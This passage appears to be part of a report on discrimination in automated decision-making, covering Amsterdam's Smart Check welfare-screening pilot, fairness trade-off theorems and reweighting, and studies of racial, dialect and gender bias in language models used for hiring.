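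The résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues produced a much larger effect. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two white candidates and two from one other racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without recommendations, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the others. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured them 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, participants favoured those 91 per cent of the time. When the AI had a milder bias towards white candidates, based on tests of real language models, participants favoured white candidates 75 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI did.

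The 90 per cent figure needs care because it comes from the most extreme condition, and the four main candidates were so similar that following the AI may have seemed a sensible way to break a tie. In the 2024 experiment by Avery and colleagues, evaluators could give any score and rarely came close to the AI's. Wilson's participants did their unaided round first, so the experiment shows that they followed a biased recommendation, but not whether they kept the bias afterwards. The experiment is stronger evidence about human review, and in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* the researchers argue that rules requiring such review do not deal with the AI's influence on reviewers.

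### Replacing the software

Removing machine bias requires someone to look for it, have access to the system and its data, and have a reason to act. When those conditions are met, a firm can replace its software overnight, which is the usual reply to claims that machine bias persists. No one can change the habits of thousands of managers that quickly, and the American hiring experiments suggest that those habits survive even when the managers change.

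William Evans met the first two conditions at St George's, but his line manager wanted to keep the matter quiet. The outside researchers who studied pymetrics needed the company's agreement. They published the racial gaps in 2026, more than three years after the last application they studied. If they had found the gaps in 2019, the company could have changed the models while people were still applying.

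A reason to act may be the hardest condition to meet. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. They described ethical commitments as largely voluntary, and some had to justify work on fairness in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance targets. Nine interviews cannot show how common this is, but the incentives make it plausible. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant loses a good worker, but that loss doesn't appear in its accounts, while the cost of retraining a model does. Quillian's proposal that employers publish the race of the people they hire would give them a reason to act whether a person or a model made the selection.

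Replacing a model can fail even when all three conditions hold. If the lender trains its new model on the loans that the old one approved, the data will still contain no evidence that the college's later graduates repay. If an employer uses its recruiters' recent choices as labels, the new model may copy a bias that the recruiters picked up from the previous one. A new version can also introduce a new bias, and the direction of bias in language models has sometimes changed from one version to the next.

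An employer can check for most of this by keeping a fixed set of, say, 1,000 old applications and running every version of its model on them. Suppose the impact ratio for women among real applicants falls from 0.85 to 0.78 over three years. If the ratio stays at 0.85 on the old applications, the model still treats those people the same way, and the employer should look for changes in who applies or in the jobs on offer. If it falls on the old applications too, retraining has made the model worse, and a feedback loop is one possible cause. The employer can test its recruiters similarly, by giving new staff one batch of old applications before they have seen any of the model's recommendations and a different batch some months later. A control group that works without the model would show whether any change came from using it.

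## Correcting a predictive model and testing the correction in use

An employer or public body whose model turns out to be biased can try to correct it before considering anything more drastic. Amsterdam did this with a model for screening welfare applications, and gave outsiders enough data to follow the whole attempt. Such records are rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the AI systems governments use in employment and welfare.

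In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people and be right more often. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. A flag led to further checks, and staff still made the final decision.

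### What the first model got wrong

The city tested the model before using it on anyone. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the results by nationality. The model flagged 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 per cent of Dutch ones. Among applicants whom staff judged not worth investigating, it flagged 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch (the false positive rate). But among the applicants it flagged, 33.33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.60 per cent of the Dutch were not worth investigating (the false discovery rate), so a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

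These figures are enough to calculate each group's base rate, here the share of its applications that staff judged worth investigating. Among non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagged applications made up 0.5304 × 0.3333, or 17.68 per cent, of all applications and 43.88 per cent of clean ones. Clean applications were therefore 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3 per cent, of the total, which leaves a base rate of 59.7 per cent. The same steps give 47.0 per cent for Dutch applicants.

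| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating and flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 243 | 261 |
| Clean but flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Clean and not flagged | 226 | 393 |

These base rates measure staff judgements, not fraud, and are far above the roughly 7 per cent of welfare recipients whom the city's ordinary process flagged.

Which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. The city chose the share of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.7 against 13.7 per cent). People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged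 as people with Western ones.

The city's measure could miss unequal treatment of people with clean applications. If a correction had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7 per cent, the city would have counted it as a complete success. But only 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch applications were clean, so a non-Dutch person with a clean application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch person with one.

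A result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why the false positive rate matters most to someone who has done nothing wrong. If a policy gives everyone flagged one penalty and everyone else a milder one, the average difference in penalty between blameless people in two groups is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. If each flag had delayed a payment by 14 days, non-Dutch people with clean applications would have waited an average of 14 × 0.18, or about two and a half, days longer than Dutch people with clean applications.

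### Why the error measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova also linked the measures in one equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. FNR is its false negative rate, the share of people who should be flagged whom the model misses. Then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For non-Dutch applicants this gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26, which match the reported rates. If the city had made the false discovery rate and the false negative rate the same for both groups, the last two terms would be equal, but the first would still be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch person with a clean application would then be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch person with one.

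Chouldechova wanted to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica had criticised it for wrongly flagging black defendants far more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both claims were correct. In the records, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones had reoffended, and because these rates differed, a tool with equally reliable flags could not also have equal error rates.

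*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for scores. The theorem concerns three conditions. A score of 0.6 should mean a 60 per cent chance of the predicted outcome in every group. The average score of people who turn out to have that outcome should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who turn out not to have it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of these exceptions is nearly true.

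If a yes-or-no flag never flags anyone wrongly, its false positive and false discovery rates are zero for every group, and its false negative rates can also be equal, even when base rates differ. But a clearance is then less reliable in the group with the higher base rate, because a larger share of the people cleared there should have been flagged. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) rules out this case by requiring both flags and clearances to be equally reliable across groups. Equal error rates then again require equal base rates or perfect prediction.

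The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but it does not imply that narrowing the gap on one measure must widen it on another. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it compares debiasing to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. Suppose the city had found better information about applicants, and in each group a new model caught 70 per cent of the cases worth investigating, with 10 per cent of its flags wrong. The false positive rates would be 11.5 and 6.9 per cent, a smaller gap than before. The gaps in the other two error measures would disappear, and the gap in flagging rates would roughly halve.

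Amsterdam did face a trade-off, because reducing one disparity in the first model would tend to widen another. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would tend to make the remaining flags more reliable still.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that their result holds however the scores are produced, including by people. Amsterdam's caseworkers could not have equalised every measure of fairness at once either, so the theorem does not support the claim that machine bias differs in kind.

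### Three places to intervene

Of the three places to intervene (the data, the training and the outputs), Amsterdam chose the data and reweighted its past cases. For someone in group *s* with label *y*, the weight is

*w*(*s*, *y*) = P(*s*) P(*y*) / P(*s*, *y*)

The top of the fraction is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 400 of non-Western applicants and 600 of Western applicants, and staff judged half of the total worth investigating.

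| Past cases | Number | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, clean | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, clean | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so proxies for nationality are less useful to the model. Weighting guarantees this balance only in the training data. The model may still flag new applicants at different rates across groups, and equal error rates are even less assured. To build the model, someone must hold and use data on applicants' nationality or race, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. An organisation that has stopped collecting such information, as Jobindex did with sex, would have to guess each person's group to use the method.

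During training, engineers can penalise inequality by having the program minimise the error plus λ times the gap between groups, where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model is wrong about 20 per cent of people with a gap of 18 points, and another is wrong about 22 per cent with a gap of 4. With λ at 0.1, they score 0.218 and 0.224, so the program selects the first. With λ at 0.2, they score 0.236 and 0.228, so it selects the second. A stricter method can hold the chosen gap within a set limit on the training data, but again not on new people. The finished model does not need race as an input, so two people whose other details are identical get the same score. A rejected applicant could still argue that the designers chose this model because of its racial results and that this is disparate treatment.

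The outputs are the easiest thing to correct, because engineers can leave the model alone and set a separate cutoff for each group. They can adjust the cutoffs to equalise one measure, such as the false positive rate, on the data they use to set them, but they usually can't equalise the false negative rate as well with cutoffs alone. The method is legally vulnerable because openly using different cutoffs for different groups is disparate treatment on its face. If Amsterdam had kept the cutoff at 0.56 for Dutch applicants and raised it to 0.65 for others, a Dutch applicant with a score of 0.60 would have faced an investigation and a foreign applicant with the same score would not have. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

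### From the test to the pilot

Amsterdam reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality, as in the table. In the next round of testing, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of applicants in both groups. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely closed too. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

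Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially in the test. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials that fairness by nationality would not guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women. Suppose the four combinations of sex and nationality are equally large, and the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of Dutch men and of migrant women, but 10 per cent of Dutch women and of migrant men. The average is then 15 per cent for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, so checking sex and nationality separately would not reveal the bias.

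In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias by nationality reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. Investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce them, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to need investigating than those caseworkers picked. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. By then it had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, according to the Pulitzer Center.

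### Which causes anyone can name

The rise in investigations is the easiest failure to explain. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, because the city built the training set from people whom someone already had reason to investigate. The pilot covered everyone who applied, and a score that is right for one population can be wrong for another. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7 per cent of new applicants do, and that cases which deserve investigation look the same in both populations, as do cases which don't. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 1.27 in the training set but only about 0.10 among new applicants, which is about a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

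The labels were also a known problem, because city staff admitted that deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective interpretation. If past investigators had looked harder at migrants' files, they would have found more mistakes there, and the model would have learned to associate migrants with more mistakes. Reweighting by nationality adjusts for that association without showing whether migrants actually made more mistakes.

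No one has established why the bias changed direction. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the gaps, which depend on how many people in each group have scores near the cutoff. The applicants or the investigators' standards may have changed. The city had earlier found that its caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This may be a coincidence, or something about those applications, or how investigators judge them, may make a clean file from a woman or a Dutch national look suspicious at first. The sources disagree on whether the city could have checked. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the old process entirely, which left nothing to compare it with.

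Part of the reversal may also have been chance. Counting only the errors within each group leaves analysts with small numbers, even in a large pilot. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed limit often raise false alarms about small groups. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women against 80 men. If the model treated the sexes identically, a difference at least that large would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. If the rate for men were 20 per cent, a relative difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The near-perfect equality in the earlier test may also have been partly chance.

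### Who pays for a smaller gap

A correction can also work as designed and still do harm. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied this with simulated patients, so they knew every patient's true condition and could rule out biased labels. They generated 10,000 patients at a time, trained models on 7,000 with and without reweighting, and tested the models on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times for each of six combinations of group size and disease rate.

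In one combination, a minority made up 20 per cent of patients and had the disease more often than the majority (13.5 against 10 per cent). Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. But about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more sick people in the minority, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. This meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority patients. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy and the gap would not have detected the additional missed cases.

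Reweighting harms the minority more because it pulls each group's predictions towards the population average, which lies close to the majority's rate. In this case it multiplied every minority patient's odds of disease by about 0.77. A patient with an estimated 55 per cent chance of disease would drop to 49 per cent, just below the cutoff for a diagnosis. When the group with more disease was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only two points.

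Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Ionescu and colleagues found a partial case, since reweighting also caught more of the sick people in the majority. Amsterdam could easily have produced a pure case. Its first model wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. The city could have reached equality on its chosen measure by investigating another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, all with clean applications, without wrongly flagging any fewer non-Dutch applicants.

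The objection is strong against anyone who cares only about the gap, but it doesn't apply to every correction. If the city can carry out only 500 investigations, sparing one group will usually mean investigating more of another, which shares a fixed burden more evenly rather than adding to it. Whether lower scores harm a group also depends on what a high score leads to, which is treatment in medicine but was an investigation in Amsterdam. The labels may also be biased. Ionescu and colleagues note that doctors are less likely to screen minority women for postpartum depression, so the records may show too few cases among them. Reweighting would then raise these women's scores and could correct the bias.

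A city or hospital can guard against levelling down by reporting each group's error rates before and after the correction. If the gap narrows while every rate stays level or falls, the correction has hurt no group by that measure. If one group's rate has risen, someone should have to justify the increase to that group.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Critics of correction usually object that it makes predictions worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tested this with the COMPAS data. They trained a range of models under a fairness constraint and compared the most accurate model with one that classified Black and other defendants as high risk at almost the same rate. The second model was 31 per cent less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent less accurate for others.

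The constrained model rated far fewer people high risk. Among Black defendants, the number rated high risk who were not rearrested within two years fell from 63 to 2, while the number rated low risk who were rearrested rose from 107 to 250. Among other defendants, the first number fell from 27 to 1 and the second rose from 124 to 171. This appears to be the harm that critics of fairness constraints predict, because courts would release more people who are later rearrested.

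Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is the wrong measure, because arrests are a biased stand-in for the crimes that courts care about. According to figures they cite, Black people account for 29 per cent of American drug arrests but only about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If a model learns from a label that overstates one group's risk, lowering that group's scores makes them worse predictions of arrest but possibly better predictions of crime. The uncorrected model is also a poor benchmark, because it enlarged the disparity in its training data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a standard model trained on those data.

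This is the best available defence of correction, and it answers anyone who treats lost accuracy on a biased label as a loss to public safety. It does not show that correction does no harm to public safety. Nobody has a record of all the crimes that released defendants committed, so nobody can check whether the constrained model predicts them better. Equal high-risk rates would be the right correction if Black and other defendants reoffended equally often. If the true difference is smaller than the difference in arrests but not zero, equalising the rates corrects too much. The drug figures are also little help in judging violent crime, which is what the courts most want to predict.

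The same article reports that, on American mortgage data, a fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Approvals of other applicants also rose, by about 6 per cent, so the gap did not narrow at their expense. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for Black applicants and by two for others, and false positives more than quadrupled. But the label was whether a lender had approved the loan, so a false positive was someone whom a lender had refused, not someone who failed to repay. Many of the new "errors" were corrections if those refusals were discriminatory, but if the refusals were sound, some borrowers got loans they could not afford. The data contain no repayments, so they cannot be used to tell which is true.

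A developer can sometimes reduce disparity without losing accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction task almost always has several equally accurate models, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest disparity. This is worth trying before imposing a constraint that reduces accuracy, although the vendor that debiased every one of its hiring models still had adverse impact in a tenth of positions.

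After Amsterdam's Smart Check model failed its pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose own errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city has several times postponed a report it promised on that bias. It found the model's failure within months because it was measuring the model's results. The pilot is weak evidence that machine discrimination differs in kind from human bias, because Amsterdam applied no remedy to its caseworkers that could be compared with the one that failed on the model.

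### A better trial

The city could have avoided some of these uncertainties by scoring several months of real applications without acting on the scores, then setting the cutoff so that the number of flags matched the number of investigations it wanted. That would have dealt with the excess of flags before it harmed any applicant.

Next, it could have run the original model, the corrected model and the caseworkers on the same new applications. If all three wrongly flagged more women, the cause would probably lie in the applications or in the investigators' judgements. If only the corrected model did, the reweighting would be the most likely cause. Investigators should not know which of the three had flagged a file, since knowing could affect how thoroughly they investigate it.

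The city also needed to investigate a random sample of the applications that nobody flagged. It had counted an unflagged application as correctly cleared when caseworkers agreed that it needed no investigation. If the model and the caseworkers missed the same mistakes, the city would never have found out, and its measured false negative rates would have been too low. These checks would burden people nobody suspected, so the sample should be small and the checks no more intrusive than necessary.

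A model can also have equal error rates across groups but reach its scores for different reasons in each. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one characteristic and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out. The proposed test breaks each score down into the contribution of every input, and trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently even though the totals match. This test would have been fairly easy to run on Smart Check, because the city had deliberately chosen a type of model whose scores people can break down.

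Finally, the trial would have to be larger. If the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, the city would need about 3,200 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many applications as the pilot handled in about three months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, which would have been about long enough at the pilot's pace.

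## Correcting bias in language models

Amsterdam's engineers had one question to answer, 15 facts about each applicant and a record of past investigations to use as labels. The developer of a general-purpose language model has none of these. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and then to follow instructions, and each customer decides what to use it for by writing a prompt. One customer may use it to rank job applicants, while another uses it to mark essays or summarise patients' notes.

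This makes the methods for single-purpose models hard to apply. Reweighting needs a group and a label for every past case. Internet text doesn't record the author's race, and the label is the next word, not a decision about a person. An engineer can narrow the gap in selection rates for one hiring prompt, but that is little evidence that the model will mark essays fairly, or even that it will be fair with a different hiring prompt. Proxies are also harder to remove. Amsterdam could leave out postcodes, but the grammar of a covering letter can carry information about race, and the employer wants the model to judge the letter.

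### What earlier corrections left behind

Before chatbots were common, language software represented each word by a word vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "nurse" might lie closer to "she" than to "he". One correction subtracted each job title's component along the direction from "he" to "she", which left "nurse" equally close to both. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two debiasing methods and found that the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For instance, "nurse" could still lie beside "receptionist" because people write about the two jobs in similar ways. A program that learned to give a lower score to one would then tend to give a lower score to the other. They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

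*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models judged people who wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and people who wrote in standard American English. The models received no information about the writers' race. Training with human feedback had reduced open prejudice against African Americans, but the models still associated the dialect with traits such as laziness. Making the models larger did not solve the problem either.

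Models available in early 2026 still had this bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects with the same content. On average, they called the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. All 19 models showed both gaps, although five of the hireability gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

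When Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography, the result reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by three points on average. An auditor who only swapped names would conclude that these models favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that companies corrected the form of bias that is easiest for outsiders to check, though only the companies could confirm this.

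The dialect texts combined many features of African American English, and few people write job applications that way, so the result matters more for transcripts of recorded interviews, which preserve the grammar of speech. Whether a text sounds professional depends partly on convention, so the hireability gap is better evidence of prejudice than the larger gap on professionalism. Törnberg did not give the texts to recruiters, so the study cannot show whether the models were more biased than people. It ended in March 2026, before the release of the newest models.

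The size of the dialect gap depends on how an employer uses the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair said the same thing in the two dialects. The models rated the African American English tweets as less articulate even when given one tweet at a time. When the models were given both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's standardised gaps were 52 per cent larger on average. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps in these side-by-side comparisons further for two of the three models. Training may therefore have reduced open prejudice less than the 2024 study implied.

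### Asking for fairness

The easiest correction is to tell the model to be fair, which any customer can do. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested how much prompts change a model's existing bias. They gave models sentences that mention two jobs and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter rang the receptionist because she was late", and asked who the pronoun referred to. In half the sentences, the grammar allowed either answer. For each of 40 jobs, they measured the difference between how often the model chose that job when the pronoun was "he" and how often it did when the pronoun was "she", then averaged the sizes of these differences.

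They measured this bias both when a model continued a text and when it answered a question. The two sets of figures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. The same jobs leaned towards the same sex in both cases, though the size of the bias could differ. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 points while the pattern across jobs hardly changed.

Instructions to avoid bias had little effect. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the average bias was 27.8 points with an ordinary question, 25.8 with an anti-bias instruction, and about 29 when the model had to check its own answer for stereotypes. Replacing the revealing words with neutral placeholders, then asking again with the original words, cut the bias to 5.7 points. But the same technique barely changed the pattern across jobs in two other models, Mistral and Falcon. Telling Llama 3 8B the opposite of each stereotype,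 for example that most receptionists are men, cut the bias to 9.3 points but also tended to reverse which sex the model associated with each job.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring, a task very different from pronoun puzzles. They gave the models real résumés, changed the names to signal race and sex, and added one of four instructions against discrimination. With only these basic prompts, the instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added details that an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black or female applicants. In one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

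Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When given details about the company Meta and asked to answer only yes or no, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference. An employer that tested only the bare prompt would therefore have learned little about the one it planned to use. Even the fuller prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so a real system might behave differently again.

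Reading the models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. When Karvonen and Marks changed only the signals of race or sex on résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 of them, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models to explain their decisions, to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, or to do both. None of these prompts consistently reduced bias, but asking for reasons made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

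The same seven models also show why "less biased against women" is too vague a goal. Overall, they were more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most recommended lower pay for women. A correction that made every answer more favourable to women would have narrowed the pay gap and widened the hiring gap.

Bias training for people has modest effects too, so the weakness of anti-bias prompts doesn't separate machines from people.

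### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex that a model uses, instead of telling the model to ignore it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. The researchers ran invented scenarios through the model, averaged the activations for the white and Black versions, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction for race. They did the same for sex. They then moved the activations for every résumé to a neutral midpoint along each direction:

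*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length one, *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the white average is 5 and the Black average is 1, so *b* is 3. The edit moves a résumé at 4.6 down by 1.6 and a résumé at 1.2 up by 1.8. Both end at 3, and the rest of their activations stay the same. The edit repeats in every layer while the model runs.

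In the four open models that the researchers edited, the remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. When a college was the only clue to race, the unedited models favoured applicants from alumni groups of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Removing the direction for race reduced this preference too, although the researchers had found that direction without using any colleges. The edit lowered three of the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and the fourth's by 3.7.

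No one can perform a comparable operation on a recruiter, which supports Mullainathan's view that machines are easier to correct. But removing one direction can leave information about the group in others, as happened with word vectors. Karvonen and Marks measured whether decisions became equal, not whether all the information had gone. Equal decisions are what an applicant needs, but the researchers checked for them only between Black and white applicants and between men and women, not across dialects. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer who uses a closed model over the internet would need the company that runs it to make the edit.

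### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) used it in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* to correct a bias against hedged answers, which are softened with phrases such as "I think". They prepared a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions. Seven models scored the confident answers an average of 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. Prompting the models not to penalise hedging reduced that gap by only 11 per cent.

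The researchers then trained five of the models to score both versions of an answer alike. They report that the gap between the two scores fell by 66 per cent, but that figure compares the five trained models with the original seven. Among the same five models, the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.23 points, or 59 per cent. The reduction ranged from 4 per cent in one model to 93 per cent in another.

This correction would probably do little for women as a group. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Some of the paired answers also differed in substance. In one pair, only the confident candidate mentioned using task management tools, which an interviewer might fairly reward. A smaller gap doesn't show that the scores are still useful, because a model that gave every answer a 3 would have no gap.

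Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give the African American English version of a tweet the score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions narrowed for about half of the 12 traits and widened for others. When it compared the versions side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The target scores came from tweets that the model had rated singly, which may be why the correction did not carry over to comparisons. An employer who fine-tunes a model to score applicants should therefore test it again before using it to rank them.

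### Fourteen models and a change of direction

Companies also retrain their own models between releases, and customers get the results whether or not they asked for a correction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using a test based on Kline's experiment with large employers. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of candidates, each pair identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

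The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times, a difference equal to 2.12 per cent of all pairs. Kline's team had found a gap of about the same size among human employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and four had no significant gap. The other two also leaned towards Black names, but by margins that could be due to chance after allowing for the number of models tested.

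| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points | Favoured names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 2.12 | White |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 0.61 | Black |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 0.14 | No significant gap |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.01 | Black |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | November 2024 | 0.16 | No significant gap |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points, but no significant racial gap, so passing a test for racial bias is weak evidence that a model treats men and women equally.

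These averages also hide many individual decisions that depended on a name. Llama 3.1 8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it accepted only the Black candidate about 2,180 times and only the white candidate about 1,460 times. If those numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but the name would still have decided the same share of pairs.

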